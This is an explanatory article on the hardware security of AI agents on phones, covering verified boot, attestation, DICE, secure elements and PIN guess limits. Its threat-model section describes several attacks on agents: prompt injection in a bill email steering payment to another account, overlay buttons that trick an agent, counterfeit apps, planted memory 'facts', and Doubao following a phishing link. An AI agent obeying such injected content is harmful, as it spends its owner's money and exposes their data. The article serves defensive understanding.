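# Hardware security for AI agents on phones: secure chips, isolated execution and security updates

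## What a phone agent can reach and who might attack it

A phone agent is software that uses a language model to plan and carry out tasks for the phone's owner through apps and services. When the owner asks it to order groceries or move a meeting, it looks up what it needs on the phone, picks an app and operates it. Google's Gemini works this way on some Android phones, and the Chinese company ByteDance ships an agent called Doubao Mobile Assistant. Apple released an agent called Siri AI on 14 September 2026.

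Hardware security means protections that rely on the phone's chips and can still work when ordinary software fails. A phone can check its software's signatures at startup, keep keys in a separate processor that never releases them, and block the operating system from parts of memory. Phone makers built the older protections for small jobs such as unlocking the screen or copy-protecting films. An agent is a much larger program that needs to read almost everything its owner reads, including material from strangers.

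### The parts of an agent

*AgenTEE* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a language model joined to a runtime, an ordinary program that feeds the model and acts on its output. The runtime assembles the model's input from the system prompt (the developer's instructions and the list of available tools), the owner's request, the conversation history and any outside text the task has brought in. The model then produces a next step, such as searching the mailbox. The runtime carries it out, adds the result to the input and runs the model again, until the task ends.

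The model saves time by keeping a key-value cache of intermediate results for text it has already processed. This cache is effectively a second copy of what the agent has read, so an attacker who can read it may be able to reconstruct the system prompt. An attacker who can alter the cache can steer the agent without changing any visible text.

An agent running this loop can also draw on the owner's personal data. According to Sullivan's *Inside the new Siri AI and the privacy paradox of Apple Intelligence* (2026), Siri AI uses the Spotlight index of the owner's content, whatever the screen shows and a set of app actions called the App Toolbox. In Apple's June 2026 demonstration, Siri planned a World Cup party without the user opening an app. It found a mention of coconut cookies in the user's messages, drafted an invitation with the recipe and got it ready for a group chat. On Android, Google's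 *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) lists call and message logs, contacts, installed apps and screen content among the data that Gemini may collect, along with emails and files from accounts the owner connects.

An agent can act on other apps by two routes, and McCullough (2026) announced Android's versions of both in *The Intelligent OS*. One is AppFunctions, through which an app offers named operations such as "create note". According to Google's *Overview of AppFunctions*, the app's developer declares the functions and Android indexes them. The agent then searches the index, picks a function, fills in its parameters and calls it. Only "trusted, system-privileged applications" may do this, according to Google's reference page *android.app.appfunctions*. The developer utzcoz (2026) traced the checks in Android's source code in *android intelligent os core modules*. At each call, Android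 checks that the caller is the app it claims to be, that an employer's policy permits the call, that the agent has access to that app, and that the function is enabled. It then logs the call and keeps the log for seven days.

The agent uses screen automation for apps that offer no such menu. Android opens the app on a virtual display that the owner doesn't have to watch, and the agent takes screenshots and sends taps, swipes and text. A session requires a special permission, the owner's consent and an unlocked phone at the start. utzcoz also found that a session allows either only the apps named when it began or every app except the one that shows permission dialogs. Excluding that app matters because an agent that works through the screen will encounter the system's requests for access to the microphone or contacts, and *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) points out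 that deciding whether to press a button takes a different skill from finding the right one.

Other makers have given their agents far more access. In *Blind Gods and Broken Screens*, Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) listed the permissions of Doubao's automation component: it can inject input into any app, read the pixels of the screen, capture protected video output and run other apps on virtual displays. They call this "God Mode" and conclude that whoever takes over the agent has in effect taken over the phone. An older defence still worked in their tests: the agent could not see pages that an app had marked as secure with a flag that blocks screenshots.

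Both routes also let an agent use credentials it never sees. For example, if the owner is logged in to the bank's app, the agent is effectively logged in too.

### On the phone and in the cloud

Phone hardware protects only what happens on the phone, and a good part of an agent's work happens elsewhere. Apple runs two of its models on the device, one with 3 billion parameters and one with 20 billion, of which 1 to 4 billion are active at a time. Three more run on servers, in a system called Private Cloud Compute. According to Apfelpatient, a German website about Apple products, the server model for the most demanding work, including agents' use of tools, runs on Nvidia processors in Google's cloud. Apple (2026) promises that Private Cloud Compute neither stores personal data nor makes it accessible to anyone, including Apple, and invites outside experts to check. Sullivan cautions that until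 Apple opens its arrangement with Google's data centres to the same inspection, outsiders must largely take the company's word that it is secure.

Google has been vaguer. When it presented new agent features in May 2026, the consumer technology site Techlicious got no clear answer about which steps run on the phone. Google gives some details in its privacy notice. Gemini can carry out some tasks off the phone in a remote browser, where Google processes the cookies that keep the owner logged in to websites. During screen automation, Gemini takes screenshots of what the app displays, and trained reviewers look at them if the owner has left the "Keep activity" setting on.

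When an agent's model runs entirely in the cloud, everything the agent reads on the phone goes to the model's provider at every step, as *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) warns about the agents it tested. A chip in the phone can still protect the keys and stored files, but it cannot protect a copy of an email that has already left the phone.

### The layers of a phone

Google's *Android Security Paper* (2026) describes the phone as a stack with apps at the top. Android gives each app its own user number, and the kernel, the most privileged part of the main operating system, stops an app from reading another's files or memory. Engineers call this confinement a sandbox. A second set of rules, SELinux, limits even processes that run with high privileges. The agent's runtime is also at the top of the stack, as an app or a system component with unusual permissions, so the kernel can read all of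 its memory.

On newer phones, software called a hypervisor runs below the kernel and controls which memory each virtual machine can reach. Google's hypervisor, pKVM, can run a protected virtual machine, whose memory it hides from the main operating system.

Arm's TrustZone divides the main processor into a normal world, where Android and its apps run, and a secure world with its own small operating system. The secure world is the usual form of a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area of the main processor whose memory the ordinary operating system cannot read or change. On Android, the secure world matches fingerprints, holds keys and checks the PIN if no separate chip does so.

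Some phones add a separate chip called a secure element, a tamper-resistant processor with its own memory and storage that keeps keys and uses them without releasing them. Apple's counterpart, the Secure Enclave, is also a separate processor, but it is on the main chip. All the phone's security checks start from the root of trust, a component fixed in silicon that nothing else checks.

The trusted computing base of a security guarantee is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. If the guarantee is that no other app can read the agent's memory, the base includes the whole kernel, and one serious kernel bug breaks the guarantee. If the agent moves into a protected virtual machine, the base includes the hypervisor instead of the kernel. Abdollahi and colleagues put a hypervisor at about 300,000 lines of code and favour a newer Arm design that relies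 instead on a monitor of about 27,000 lines, although they had to test it on a prototype because no chips with the feature were on sale yet. Line count is a crude measure of risk, since one bad line is enough to break the guarantee, but a smaller base has fewer places for such a bug.

For a guarantee that the agent will pay only what its owner meant to pay, the trusted computing base includes the language model itself, and no arrangement of chips can change that. Abdollahi and colleagues note that such models cannot reliably tell trusted instructions from untrusted input.

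### What needs protecting

The keys are the most important thing to protect, because anyone who can use them can pass for the owner. Personal data also needs protection, both in the apps and in the copies the agent makes as it works. For some developers, the model's weights, the numbers produced by training, are a trade secret. Even public weights need protection against tampering, because removing a single critical parameter ruined a model's output in research cited by Abdollahi and colleagues. The agent's instructions should also be kept secret, because even a partial leak of a system prompt helps an attacker write text that will deceive the agent.

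Of the assets that need protection, the agent's actions are the one that designers of older phone security had least reason to consider. An agent can make a wrong payment even if every key remains in the secure chip and every file remains encrypted.

### Paying an electricity bill

Suppose an owner tells the agent to pay the electricity bill that arrived by email. The work runs roughly as follows:

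1. The runtime passes the request to the model, on the phone or in the cloud.
2. The agent calls the mail app's search function and finds the message.
3. The text of the message enters the model's input, and the model picks out the payee, the account number and the amount.
4. The agent opens the bank's app and fills in the payment form.
5. The owner looks at the payment and approves it, perhaps with a fingerprint.
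6. A key in the phone's secure hardware signs the approval, and the bank sends the money.

Current products don't go quite this far. Gemini's screen automation began with food delivery, groceries and ride-hailing. According to Google's *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps*, the agent may pause for the owner to enter passwords and payment details or finalise a transaction. Doubao refused to transfer money when Zou and colleagues asked it to. The bill-paying agent here fills in the form and leaves the approval to its owner.

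**The thief** holds the phone and may have watched the owner type the PIN. Without the PIN, the agent is of little use to him. Android encrypts the owner's files with keys tied to the lock screen and will not start a screen-automation session while the phone is locked. Help Net Security's *Android pushes new scam, theft, and AI protections in 2026 update wave* reported that Android 17 also allows fewer PIN guesses. The encryption is strongest after a restart and before the first unlock, because that unlock makes the key to emails and messages available. Android 16 can therefore restart a phone that has stayed locked for about three days. With the PIN, the thief can give the agent orders, such as paying a fake bill he has just sent. Google's Identity Check counters this by requiring a fingerprint or a face for actions such as changing the PIN or a saved passkey. The payment is protected only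 if the bank's app requires a biometric and does not accept the PIN instead.

**The malicious app** is already on the phone and doesn't need to break out of its sandbox to attack the agent. Zou and colleagues installed counterfeit versions of WeChat and Gmail, and the agent opened the fakes. A counterfeit bank app would receive payment details in the same way. They also built a helper app with permission to draw over other apps and use Android's accessibility features. When the agent opened Gmail on the virtual display, the helper app drew a notice there about a slow network, with a "Refresh" button. The agent pressed the button, which could trigger a hidden action such as confirming a subscription. A person using Gmail on the ordinary screen would not have seen the notice. Doubao is not the only vulnerable agent. *(A)I Sees What You Don't* (2026) reports attacks on five third-party phone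 agents through what they see on the screen and through debugging channels that ordinary apps rarely use. Each agent was vulnerable to at least six attacks.

**An attacker who controls the operating system** controls its kernel, so he can read the email, the agent's memory and its cache. He can change the account number after the mail app hands over the message, or show one amount on the approval screen while the form contains another. He can't reach data and code in the secure world, a protected virtual machine or a separate chip, which is why much of phone security involves moving them there.

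**An attacker who writes content the agent reads** needs only the owner's email address, not access to the phone. The bill may be forged, or it may contain a prompt injection, which is text written to make the agent follow an attacker's instructions, in this case to pay a different account. *MobileWorldSafety* (2026) calls the exposure unavoidable because receiving unverified emails, posts and messages is a core function of a phone. Zou and colleagues gave Doubao a phishing email to check. It clicked the link, and when the link failed to open, it copied the address into a browser and went there. They also warn of slower attacks, in which a planted "fact" about the owner's preferred bank stays in the agent's memory and influences later payments.

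**The owner** can also be an attacker from the model developer's standpoint. Such an owner wants to copy the weights or the system prompt from memory while the model is reading the bill, not to disrupt the payment, and can install a modified operating system to do it. The weights are on the phone only if the model runs locally, and in that case the developer needs protection from the owner. Abdollahi and colleagues designed their system for this situation, assuming that the companies supplying the model and the agent do not trust the phone's main operating system. However, they exclude physical attacks on the chip, which an owner has the access and time to attempt.

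## Verified boot and attestation: proving which software is running

Verified boot is a start-up process in which each stage checks the signature of the next before running it. It counters owners who install a modified operating system and attackers who alter the system on someone else's phone to keep control of it after a restart. In attestation, the phone's hardware signs a statement about the device and its software, which outsiders such as a bank or a model's developer can check remotely.

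### From read-only code to the operating system

Verified boot relies on hashes and digital signatures. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and any change to the file produces a different hash. The phone's maker signs the hash with a private key it keeps secret. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but only the maker can produce it.

Apple (2026) describes the iPhone's version in its platform security guide:

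1. When the phone powers up, the main processor runs the boot ROM, a small program that Apple builds into the chip and nobody can change afterwards. It contains Apple's public key.
2. The boot ROM checks Apple's signature on iBoot, the program that loads the operating system, and runs iBoot only if the signature is valid.
3. iBoot checks the kernel's signature, along with a single signed hash that covers every file on the system volume.
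4. iBoot starts the kernel.

If the phone can't load and verify iBoot, it enters a recovery mode, and the owner has to restore it to factory settings from a computer. The Secure Enclave has its own boot ROM and checks its software the same way.

Android phones follow a similar sequence. According to *Android Attestation Deep Dive*, a guide by the attestation software developer A-SIT Plus, the boot ROM checks the first bootloader against settings the maker burned into the chip. The bootloader then checks the rest of the system using Google's Android Verified Boot standard. That standard doesn't cover the bootloader itself, as U-Boot's *Android Verified Boot 2.0* notes, so the first check depends on the makers of the chip and the phone.

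The main system partition is too large to hash in full every time the phone starts. The Android Open Source Project's *Use Verified Boot* describes how Android uses a hash tree instead. The maker divides the partition into blocks, hashes each block, then hashes groups of those hashes until a single root hash remains. Only the root needs a signature. Whenever the phone reads a block, it recomputes the hashes between that block and the root. If they don't match, the phone restarts, shows an error screen and from then on stops apps from reading the damaged data.

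Verified boot prevents an attacker from making lasting changes to the system's files. But an attacker who exploits a flaw in the running kernel can still read the agent's memory until the next restart. Verified boot also doesn't check the owner's data, which no manufacturer has signed. If an attacker plants false information about the owner's bank in the agent's stored memory, as Zou and colleagues warned, it will still be there after a restart.

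### Old versions with valid signatures

An old version of Android keeps its valid signature even after someone finds a flaw in it. The Android Open Source Project describes how an attacker could exploit this. The attacker first takes over the kernel through a flaw that gives control only until the next restart, then installs an older, more vulnerable version of Android and restarts the phone into it. The flaws in that version let the attacker take permanent control and then turn off updates.

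Rollback protection stops a phone from starting older software with known flaws by keeping a version number in tamper-resistant storage. Suppose version 6 has a flaw that version 7 fixes. Once the phone has recorded the number 7, the bootloader refuses to start version 6, even though its signature is still valid. XDA Developers' *Android Oreo’s rollback protection required on phones launching with Android Pie* reports that Google required the feature on phones launching with Android 9.

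A counter of this kind reflects only the versions the phone itself has installed. Apple gives the example of a computer still at security level 1, which will accept level 2 software even if the latest level is 5 and level 2 has known flaws.

Apple approves each iPhone software installation online, which lets it block old versions. The iPhone sends Apple the hashes of the update's parts, the chip's unique identifier and a random number. Apple's server signs the request only if Apple still permits that version. The approval works only on that chip, and the random number stops an attacker from reusing an old approval. But an iPhone can't install an update without contacting Apple, and Apple alone decides which versions remain installable.

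### Secrets that depend on the software

Verified boot controls which software may run. A scheme called DICE, short for Device Identifier Composition Engine, also gives the software a secret that depends on its code. An industry standard, the Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024), sets out the basic form. After each reset, the chip reads its unique device secret (UDS), a value that differs from one device to the next. It then hashes the first code due to run and combines the two:

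```
secret = HMAC(UDS, H(code))
```

H is the hash function, and HMAC is a keyed hash, here keyed with the device secret. Nobody can predict HMAC's result without the device secret or work backwards from the result to that secret. The hardware then blocks access to the device secret until the next reset, and the code starts with its own derived secret.

Suppose version 1 of the code has the hash h1 and version 2 has the hash h2. The secrets HMAC(UDS, h1) and HMAC(UDS, h2) are unrelated, even if the versions differ by only one character. Malware that replaces version 1 can't get version 1's secret, because the malware has a different hash. But a legitimate security patch also changes the hash, so version 2 can't decrypt anything that version 1 encrypted with a key derived from version 1's secret.

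Google's *Open Profile for DICE* gets round this by deriving two secrets, one for attestation and one for sealing, which means encrypting data so that only particular software on a particular device can decrypt it:

```
CDI_Attest = KDF(32, UDS, H(code + config + authority + mode + hidden), "CDI_Attest")
CDI_Seal   = KDF(32, UDS, H(authority + mode + hidden), "CDI_Seal")
```

KDF is a key derivation function, which produces 32 bytes here, and the plus signs join the inputs end to end. "Authority" is a hash representing the public keys that verified boot trusts. "Config" covers security settings, and "mode" records whether the device started normally, for debugging or for recovery. "Hidden" is an optional extra value, such as one that changes at every factory reset. The sealing formula omits the code and the configuration, so its result stays the same when the maker issues an update:

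| What starts on the phone | Attestation secret | Sealing secret |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1, under the maker's key | A1 | S1 |
| Version 2, under the maker's key | A2 | S1 |
| Version 2, in debug mode | A3 | S2 |
| Another system, under someone else's key | A4 | S3 |

Each stage of start-up can repeat the calculation for the next stage, using its own secret in place of the device secret, so a changed bootloader changes the attestation secrets of everything that starts after it. Each stage must destroy or lock away its secret before the next one runs.

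The table also shows a weakness: the flawed version 1 still gets S1 and can open data that version 2 has sealed. Google therefore says sealing works well only alongside verified boot. It also describes versioned keys, which need an extra hardware function that derives keys for the current version and earlier ones but never for later ones. After an update, version 2 re-encrypts its data under key 2. If an attacker restores version 1, that version can derive only key 1 and can't read the data.

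Android 15 introduced a different solution for protected virtual machines, Secretkeeper. The Android Open Source Project's *Secretkeeper* describes it as a storage service that usually runs in the secure world. The virtual machine stores a random secret there with a policy on which software may retrieve it. The software must come from the same signing authority, run in the same mode and have a security version at least as high as before. According to the Android Open Source Project's *Updatable VM*, the policy's minimum security version rises each time the virtual machine retrieves its secret.

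An agent that kept its records this way would still have them after an update, but an attacker who restored an older version of the agent couldn't get them. Earlier versions of Android tied a virtual machine to the exact code it first started with, which blocked newer versions as well as older ones. Phones without Secretkeeper still have that restriction. Even on phones with Secretkeeper, a compromised operating system can't read the agent's secret but may be able to delete it.

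### Android key attestation

Android's main form of attestation certifies a cryptographic key and describes the phone that holds it. Suppose a bank's app needs a key for approving payments. The bank's server sends a challenge, a random number used only once. The app passes the challenge to the phone's secure hardware and requests a new key pair. The hardware keeps the private key and issues a certificate for the public key. This certificate includes the challenge and describes the key and the phone. A chain of further certificates links the key that signed it to a root key belonging to Google. The app sends the whole chain to the bank.

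The bank has to check the chain on its own server, because a compromised phone could approve itself. Google's Android Developers guide *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation* lists the checks. The server verifies every signature up to Google's published root, looks up each certificate on Google's revocation list and compares the description with what the bank requires. The challenge must also match, or an attacker could replay an old certificate.

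An attacker can use a genuine key to sign extra certificates with false descriptions, so the server should trust only the description closest to the root. Some phones that launched before Android 7 produce certificate chains signed with a key from Android's public source code, so anyone can forge them.

Many developers use Play Integrity, a Google service that returns a verdict on the phone and the app, instead of writing these checks themselves. *AttestLens* (MacDonald and Herwig, 2026) examined 6,281 apps that call it. Most of the calls came from third-party packages inside the apps rather than the developers' own code, but most of the apps followed Google's advice to combine the service with other defences.

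### What the bank learns about the agent

In the bill-paying task, the key that signs the owner's approval belongs to the bank's app. According to the Android Open Source Project's *Key and ID attestation*, the key's certificate shows the bank whether the bootloader was locked, whether the system was verified at startup with the maker's key, the owner's key or not at all, and which month's security patch the phone had. It also shows whether the key is in a TEE or a separate chip, and whether using it requires a fingerprint or a PIN. It can also show that the key will sign only data that the owner has confirmed through Android Protected Confirmation.

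The app's name is less trustworthy than the rest of the attestation because Android supplies it, and a compromised operating system could supply a false one. The Android Open Source Project describes the name as the platform's "belief" about which apps may use the key.

Attestation does not identify the agent. The agent fills in the form by operating the bank's app, so the bank receives the same certificate whether the agent or the owner typed the account number. If the agent is part of the system software, the bank might work out its version from the boot digest, a single hash of everything that verified boot protects. Google suggests comparing this digest with a list of known good ones. The digest does not cover an agent that the owner installs as an ordinary app.

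An agent inside a protected virtual machine could prove much more. The hypervisor first loads a small piece of trusted firmware into the virtual machine. This firmware checks the guest's kernel and derives its DICE secrets, as the Android Open Source Project's *Protected Virtual Machine Firmware* explains. The resulting certificates should form a chain that begins in the phone's boot ROM. The Android Open Source Project's *VM Remote Attestation* then describes two stages:

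1. A small helper virtual machine sends its certificate chain to a provisioning server, such as Google's. The server compares the chain's root key with those that makers registered at the factory. It also looks for a marker that only the genuine helper receives at start-up.
2. The helper compares the agent's chain with its own. If the agent's virtual machine started in the expected environment, the helper certifies a new key that only this virtual machine holds.

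The final certificate contains the bank's challenge and a flag that is true only if every stage started in normal mode. It also lists each software package in the virtual machine, with its name, security version, code hash and signing authority. The bank could therefore recognise a particular release of a particular agent:

| Fact about the payment | Certificate for the bank app's key | Certificate for an agent in a protected virtual machine |
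|---|---|---|
| The phone started approved software | Yes | Yes, if every stage was in normal mode |
| Age of the software | Month of the security patch | Security version of each package |
| The key requires a fingerprint or PIN | Yes | No |
| Which agent filled in the form | No | Hash and signer of its packages |
| What the agent had read | No | No |

This is still mostly a possibility. Google strongly recommends the feature from Android 15 but doesn't require it, and supports it only for Microdroid, a cut-down Android for virtual machines. According to the Android Open Source Project's *Security*, only apps signed with the phone's platform key can request permission to create protected virtual machines. That rules out most independent agent developers.

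### What happens after launch

Key attestation describes the phone when the hardware created the key. A certificate the bank accepted in January can't show whether the phone was attacked in March. The bank can ask for a new key and certificate, which will show the current patch level. But even a new certificate records the result of checks made at start-up. It won't show that an attacker has taken over the kernel since then, because the signed files haven't changed and their hashes still match.

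A certificate also can't show what the agent has read since it started, so it looks the same whether the agent is working from a genuine bill or a forged one. It has no field showing whether the agent's plan makes sense.

The description of the agent's code may leave out the model, the part that matters most. It lists software packages, so it won't show which model the agent uses if the agent downloads the weights separately as data. If the model runs in the cloud, the phone can attest only to the runtime.

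The certificate may also describe a different phone from the one running the app. Quarkslab, a security company, showed that someone who controls the app's running process can redirect its attestation request to another phone without attacking the hardware or using a leaked key. On newer phones, the certificate chain includes the approximate number of certificates issued to the device in the past 30 days. A count far above average suggests that one phone may be handling requests for many others.

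### Leaked attestation keys

Attestation fails if someone steals the key that signs the certificates. Makers traditionally installed these keys at the factory, in a package called a keybox. Large batches of phones share one key so that websites and apps can't use it to track an individual phone.

A-SIT Plus' *Leaked Keyboxes* explains how such keys leak. Many makers encrypt each keybox for one phone's hardware, which makes a copy useless elsewhere. Test keyboxes have no such encryption, and if a maker or supplier puts one into phones on sale, anyone who extracts it can load it onto another device. Google forbids selling phones with test keyboxes, but it can't fully automate the check for them and relies partly on makers' assurances and audits. A modified phone with a stolen key can pass as a genuine one running approved software.

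Guardsquare (2026), which sells protection for mobile apps, describes leaked keys passing through forums, chat groups and add-ons for modified phones until someone revokes them. Android Developers says Google usually revokes a key within several days of discovering the leak, but may wait if it can securely give the affected phones new keys. Once a key is revoked, every phone that shares it fails the check, including those whose owners did nothing wrong. The public revocation list identifies keys by certificate serial number, not phone model, so an owner can't easily tell from it which models a leak affects.

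Estimates of how long a leaked key stays useful vary. A-SIT Plus cites community reports that openly traded keys often last from a few days to a couple of weeks. Licel's *The Device Passes Attestation. The Attacker Says Thanks* (2026) reports that criminals are using leaked keys to defeat identity checks, and that Licel spots such keys two months early on average. Licel sells this information, so its figure warrants some caution. Both estimates could be right, because a key that thousands of people share is easier to notice than one that a few fraudsters use sparingly.

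A-SIT Plus considers phishing a cheaper and easier way to defraud bank customers on a large scale than maintaining a supply of working keys. It thinks leaked keys are more useful to people who have modified their own phones. This is a problem for a model developer who relies on attestation to keep weights from the phone's owner, because the owner may be one of those people.

Google's remedy is remote key provisioning, which replaces the shared factory key with short-lived certificates that the phone obtains online, so Google can revoke a single phone's key. Phones that launch with Android 16 support only this method, but many older ones still depend on factory keys. Google's documentation is inconsistent on whether Android 15 already required remote provisioning.

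Since 10 April 2026, phones with remote provisioning have used only a new Google root certificate, as Bayton's *What is the key attestation root certificate change in 2026?* confirms. Banks therefore have to update any server that trusts only the old root, because it will reject these phones even though they are genuine.

### Flaws in read-only boot code

Nobody can change the boot ROM, so an attacker can't tamper with it, but the maker can't repair it. The best-known example is checkm8, an exploit that the researcher axi0mX published in September 2019. It uses a flaw in the boot ROM of Apple's A5 to A11 chips, which affects iPhones from the 4S to the X. Apple could fix the flaw only in new chips, and did so from the A12 onward.

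To use the flaw, an attacker must have the phone in hand, connect it by USB cable and put it into a low-level repair mode called DFU. The attacker loses control when the phone restarts. On models with a Secure Enclave, the flaw doesn't by itself reveal the passcode or the keys that depend on it, so a thief can't use it alone to read the owner's messages. The phone's owner can do much more, because he knows the passcode and can repeat the procedure whenever he likes. He could run a modified system and inspect the memory of any agent on it.

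A boot ROM flaw can also undermine attestation. The Trusted Computing Group notes that changes to the DICE engine do not show up in the secrets it derives, so everyone has to trust the engine. An attacker who gained control before the chip locked away the device secret could compute the secrets that belong to genuine software and then sign statements in its name.

Apple has added hardware that limits the damage from some flaws of this kind. On A12 and later chips, the boot ROM records in a register when the phone enters DFU mode, and the Secure Enclave uses that record to restrict access to the owner's data. On A13 and later chips, a separate Boot Monitor hashes the Secure Enclave's software as it loads, and certain keys depend on the hash. Apple designed the monitor so that an attacker who exploits a flaw in the Secure Enclave's boot ROM still can't use those keys with different software.

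## Secure elements: keys that never leave the chip

Verified boot checks software only as the phone starts, so an attacker who later takes over the kernel can read any key in ordinary memory. A secure element is a separate, tamper-resistant processor that keeps its keys out of that memory. On a phone with an agent, the most important keys are those that unlock the owner's files or approve payments.

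### How the chip creates and uses a key

The bank app's payment key from the attestation example shows how this works:

1. The app asks Android for a new key pair and states how the key may be used.
2. Android passes the request to the secure element, which creates the private key with its own random number generator.
3. The secure element gives the app the public key. It keeps the private key, or encrypts it so that the phone can store it elsewhere without being able to read it.
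4. When the app needs a signature, it sends the data to the secure element and gets back only the signature.

The part of this system that runs in Android only packages requests and passes them on. According to the Android Open Source Project, it performs no sensitive steps, either in an app or in the kernel.

The chip needs its own initial secret from which to derive others. On iPhones since the A9 chip, the Secure Enclave generates this secret during manufacture and burns it into the silicon, so neither Apple nor its suppliers have a copy. Apple calls it the UID, for "unique ID", although it is a secret key, not a serial number. The Secure Enclave's software can encrypt data with keys derived from the UID but can't read those keys.

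The Secure Enclave uses a reserved part of the phone's main memory. Its hardware generates a new random key at each start-up, encrypts each block of data it writes there with that key, and adds a tag that reveals any change to the block. If a tag doesn't match, the Secure Enclave accepts no more requests until the phone restarts. Since the A11 chip, it also detects when an attacker puts back an old block with its old, valid tag.

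### From a PIN to the owner's files

A four-digit PIN has only 10,000 possible values, far too few for an encryption key. Phones therefore combine the PIN with a secret stored only in their hardware. A thief can't copy the encrypted files to a faster computer and guess the PIN there, because he has to make each guess on the phone.

Apple also makes each guess slow. Combining a passcode with the UID takes about 80 milliseconds, so trying every possibility would take:

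```
six lowercase letters or digits:  36^6 × 0.08 s ≈ 5.5 years
six digits:                       10^6 × 0.08 s ≈ 22 hours
four digits:                      10^4 × 0.08 s ≈ 13 minutes
```

A delay this short does little to protect a numeric PIN, so the phone must also count guesses and eventually refuse more, keeping the count where a thief can't reset it. The iPhone 5c, which had no Secure Enclave, kept it in ordinary flash memory. In 2016 Sergei Skorobogatov of the University of Cambridge removed that memory chip, copied it and restored the copy after every six guesses to reset the count. His parts cost less than $100, and he estimated that finding a four-digit passcode would take about 40 hours.

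iPhones released since autumn 2020 keep the count in a second tamper-resistant chip, which only the Secure Enclave can use:

1. The Secure Enclave combines the passcode with the UID and sends the result to the storage chip.
2. The storage chip adds one to its counter before it checks anything.
3. If the counter has passed the limit, which is ten on an iPhone, the chip erases the secret that the owner's files depend on.
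4. Otherwise, the chip checks the result. If it is correct, the chip releases the secret and sets the counter back to zero.

The chip counts each guess before checking it, so a thief can't avoid the count by cutting the power during the check. The released secret helps unlock a small set of class keys, which unlock a separate key for each file.

Android's counterpart is a service called Weaver, which has to run on a separate secure element. The Android Open Source Project describes it as a set of slots, each pairing a hash of a user's PIN with a long random secret. Weaver releases the secret only in response to the right hash, and it limits the number of guesses. Android needs both the hash and the secret to unlock the owner's files and any keys that require the owner's approval. Phones without Weaver use a service called Gatekeeper, which usually runs in the TEE.

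A separate secure element is too slow to encrypt every file, so it releases one secret and faster hardware does the rest. Releasing the secret still causes a noticeable delay, so Android 17 can wake the chip when the owner starts typing the PIN. The Android Open Source Project says this saves up to 200 milliseconds.

By default, the files of third-party iPhone apps stay readable from the first unlock after a restart until the next restart, even while the screen is locked. An app can choose a stricter protection class, whose key the phone discards about ten seconds after locking. But an agent that works while the phone is locked can't use that class for files it needs to read, so an attacker who takes over the kernel of the locked phone can read those files too.

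### Apple, Google and Samsung compared

Apple puts its Secure Enclave on the main chip, while Google's Titan chips are separate. Samsung's counterpart, Knox Vault, is in selected Galaxy phones from the S21 onwards. In *Knox Vault*, Samsung describes it as an isolated subsystem with its own processor and memory, connected to dedicated storage. According to XDA, that storage has its own secure core.

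StrongBox is Android's interface to a phone's secure element, along with the rules that the hardware must meet. Android Developers' *Android Keystore system* explains that the hardware can be a separate chip or a secure area built into the main chip.

| Design | Processor | Memory and storage | Outside evaluation or proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Secure Enclave | Its own, on the main chip | Encrypted part of main memory, with a secure storage chip since the A12 | Mathematical proof that its public-key encryption is correct, since the A13 |
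| Google Titan M2 | Separate chip | Its own | Certified under PP0084, a standard for secure chips |
| Google Titan M3 | Separate chip | Its own | PP0084 evaluation still under way in September 2026 |
| Samsung Knox Vault | Its own, in an isolated subsystem | Its own memory and a separate storage device | Components evaluated under PP0084 |
| Any StrongBox hardware | Its own | No cache or working memory shared with the main processor | Laboratory tests against highly capable attackers |

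The Titan M3 is in the Pixel 11 series. TNW's *Google's new Tensor G6 brings performance, efficiency, and post-quantum security* reported that Google said the chip is certified at the level used for SIM and bank cards, but Google's own list of certifications gives its status as "Ongoing".

The Android Open Source Project requires StrongBox hardware to resist physical penetration and glitching (disturbing a chip's power or clock to make it skip a step). The hardware must not leak secrets through its timing, power use, heat or radio emissions, and it needs an internal clock that the main processor can't change. The rules also ban shared working memory, which is stricter than Apple's design, where the Secure Enclave encrypts its part of the main memory.

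Android strongly recommends StrongBox but doesn't require it. If an app tries to create a key in StrongBox on a phone that lacks it, the attempt fails, and the app can create the key in the TEE instead.

The rules also recommend protection against insiders at the phone's maker, because someone with the maker's signing keys could write firmware that makes the secure element leak its secrets. The suggested defence is for the chip to accept new firmware only after the owner has entered the PIN or password.

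### How many guesses a thief gets

If the owner chose the PIN at random, the thief's chance of success is the number of guesses divided by the number of possible PINs:

| Policy | Guesses | Four digits | Six digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android 16's minimum, over five years | 1,800 | 18% | 0.18% |
| Android's new default | 20 | 0.2% | 0.002% |
| New Samsung phones with One UI 9 | 13 | 0.13% | 0.0013% |
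| iPhone | 10 | 0.1% | 0.001% |

Under the old Android minimum, a thief could make 110 guesses in the first day. The Android Open Source Project now allows 12. The thief must wait one minute after the fifth wrong guess, four hours after the tenth and 41 days after the fifteenth. The wait after the nineteenth is nine years, so he would make his last guess about 13 and a half years after the first.

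This limit arrived in Android 16 QPR2, a quarterly update, although it is often described as new in Android 17. Android Authority's *Android 17's new lock screen trick* also gives this order of events. Android 17 mostly made the limit easier for owners to deal with. It displays long waits in hours or days rather than seconds, links to recovery help and, on phones with Weaver, shows the owner when a wrong guess is a repeat. Where the phone can detect repeats, they don't count towards the limit, which makes no difference to a competent thief because he wouldn't try the same PIN twice.

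Not every phone with Android 17 has the new limit. The general compatibility rules for that version still require only a 30-second wait from the tenth failure, rising gradually to a day, and only recommend stopping at 20 failures. Samsung has its own policy, described in *One UI 9.0 lockscreen security policy changes* (2026). A Galaxy phone sold with One UI 9 locks permanently at the thirteenth failure, and the owner can then only erase it. A phone updated to One UI 9 keeps the old policy until its owner performs a factory reset.

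For phones that can't update the software in their secure hardware, Android offers a second counter in the operating system. This counter slows a thief at the lock screen, but an attacker who has taken over the operating system can presumably bypass it.

People don't choose PINs at random, and this makes a thief's odds much better than the table suggests. *This PIN Can Be Easily Guessed* (2020) asked 1,220 people in the United States to choose a PIN for a phone. The researchers then simulated a thief who tries the most popular PINs first, using lists drawn from earlier leaks and data collections:

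| Guesses | Four-digit PINs opened | Six-digit PINs opened |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.6% | 6.5% |
| 30 | 7.6% | 8.9% |
| 100 | 16.2% | 13.3% |

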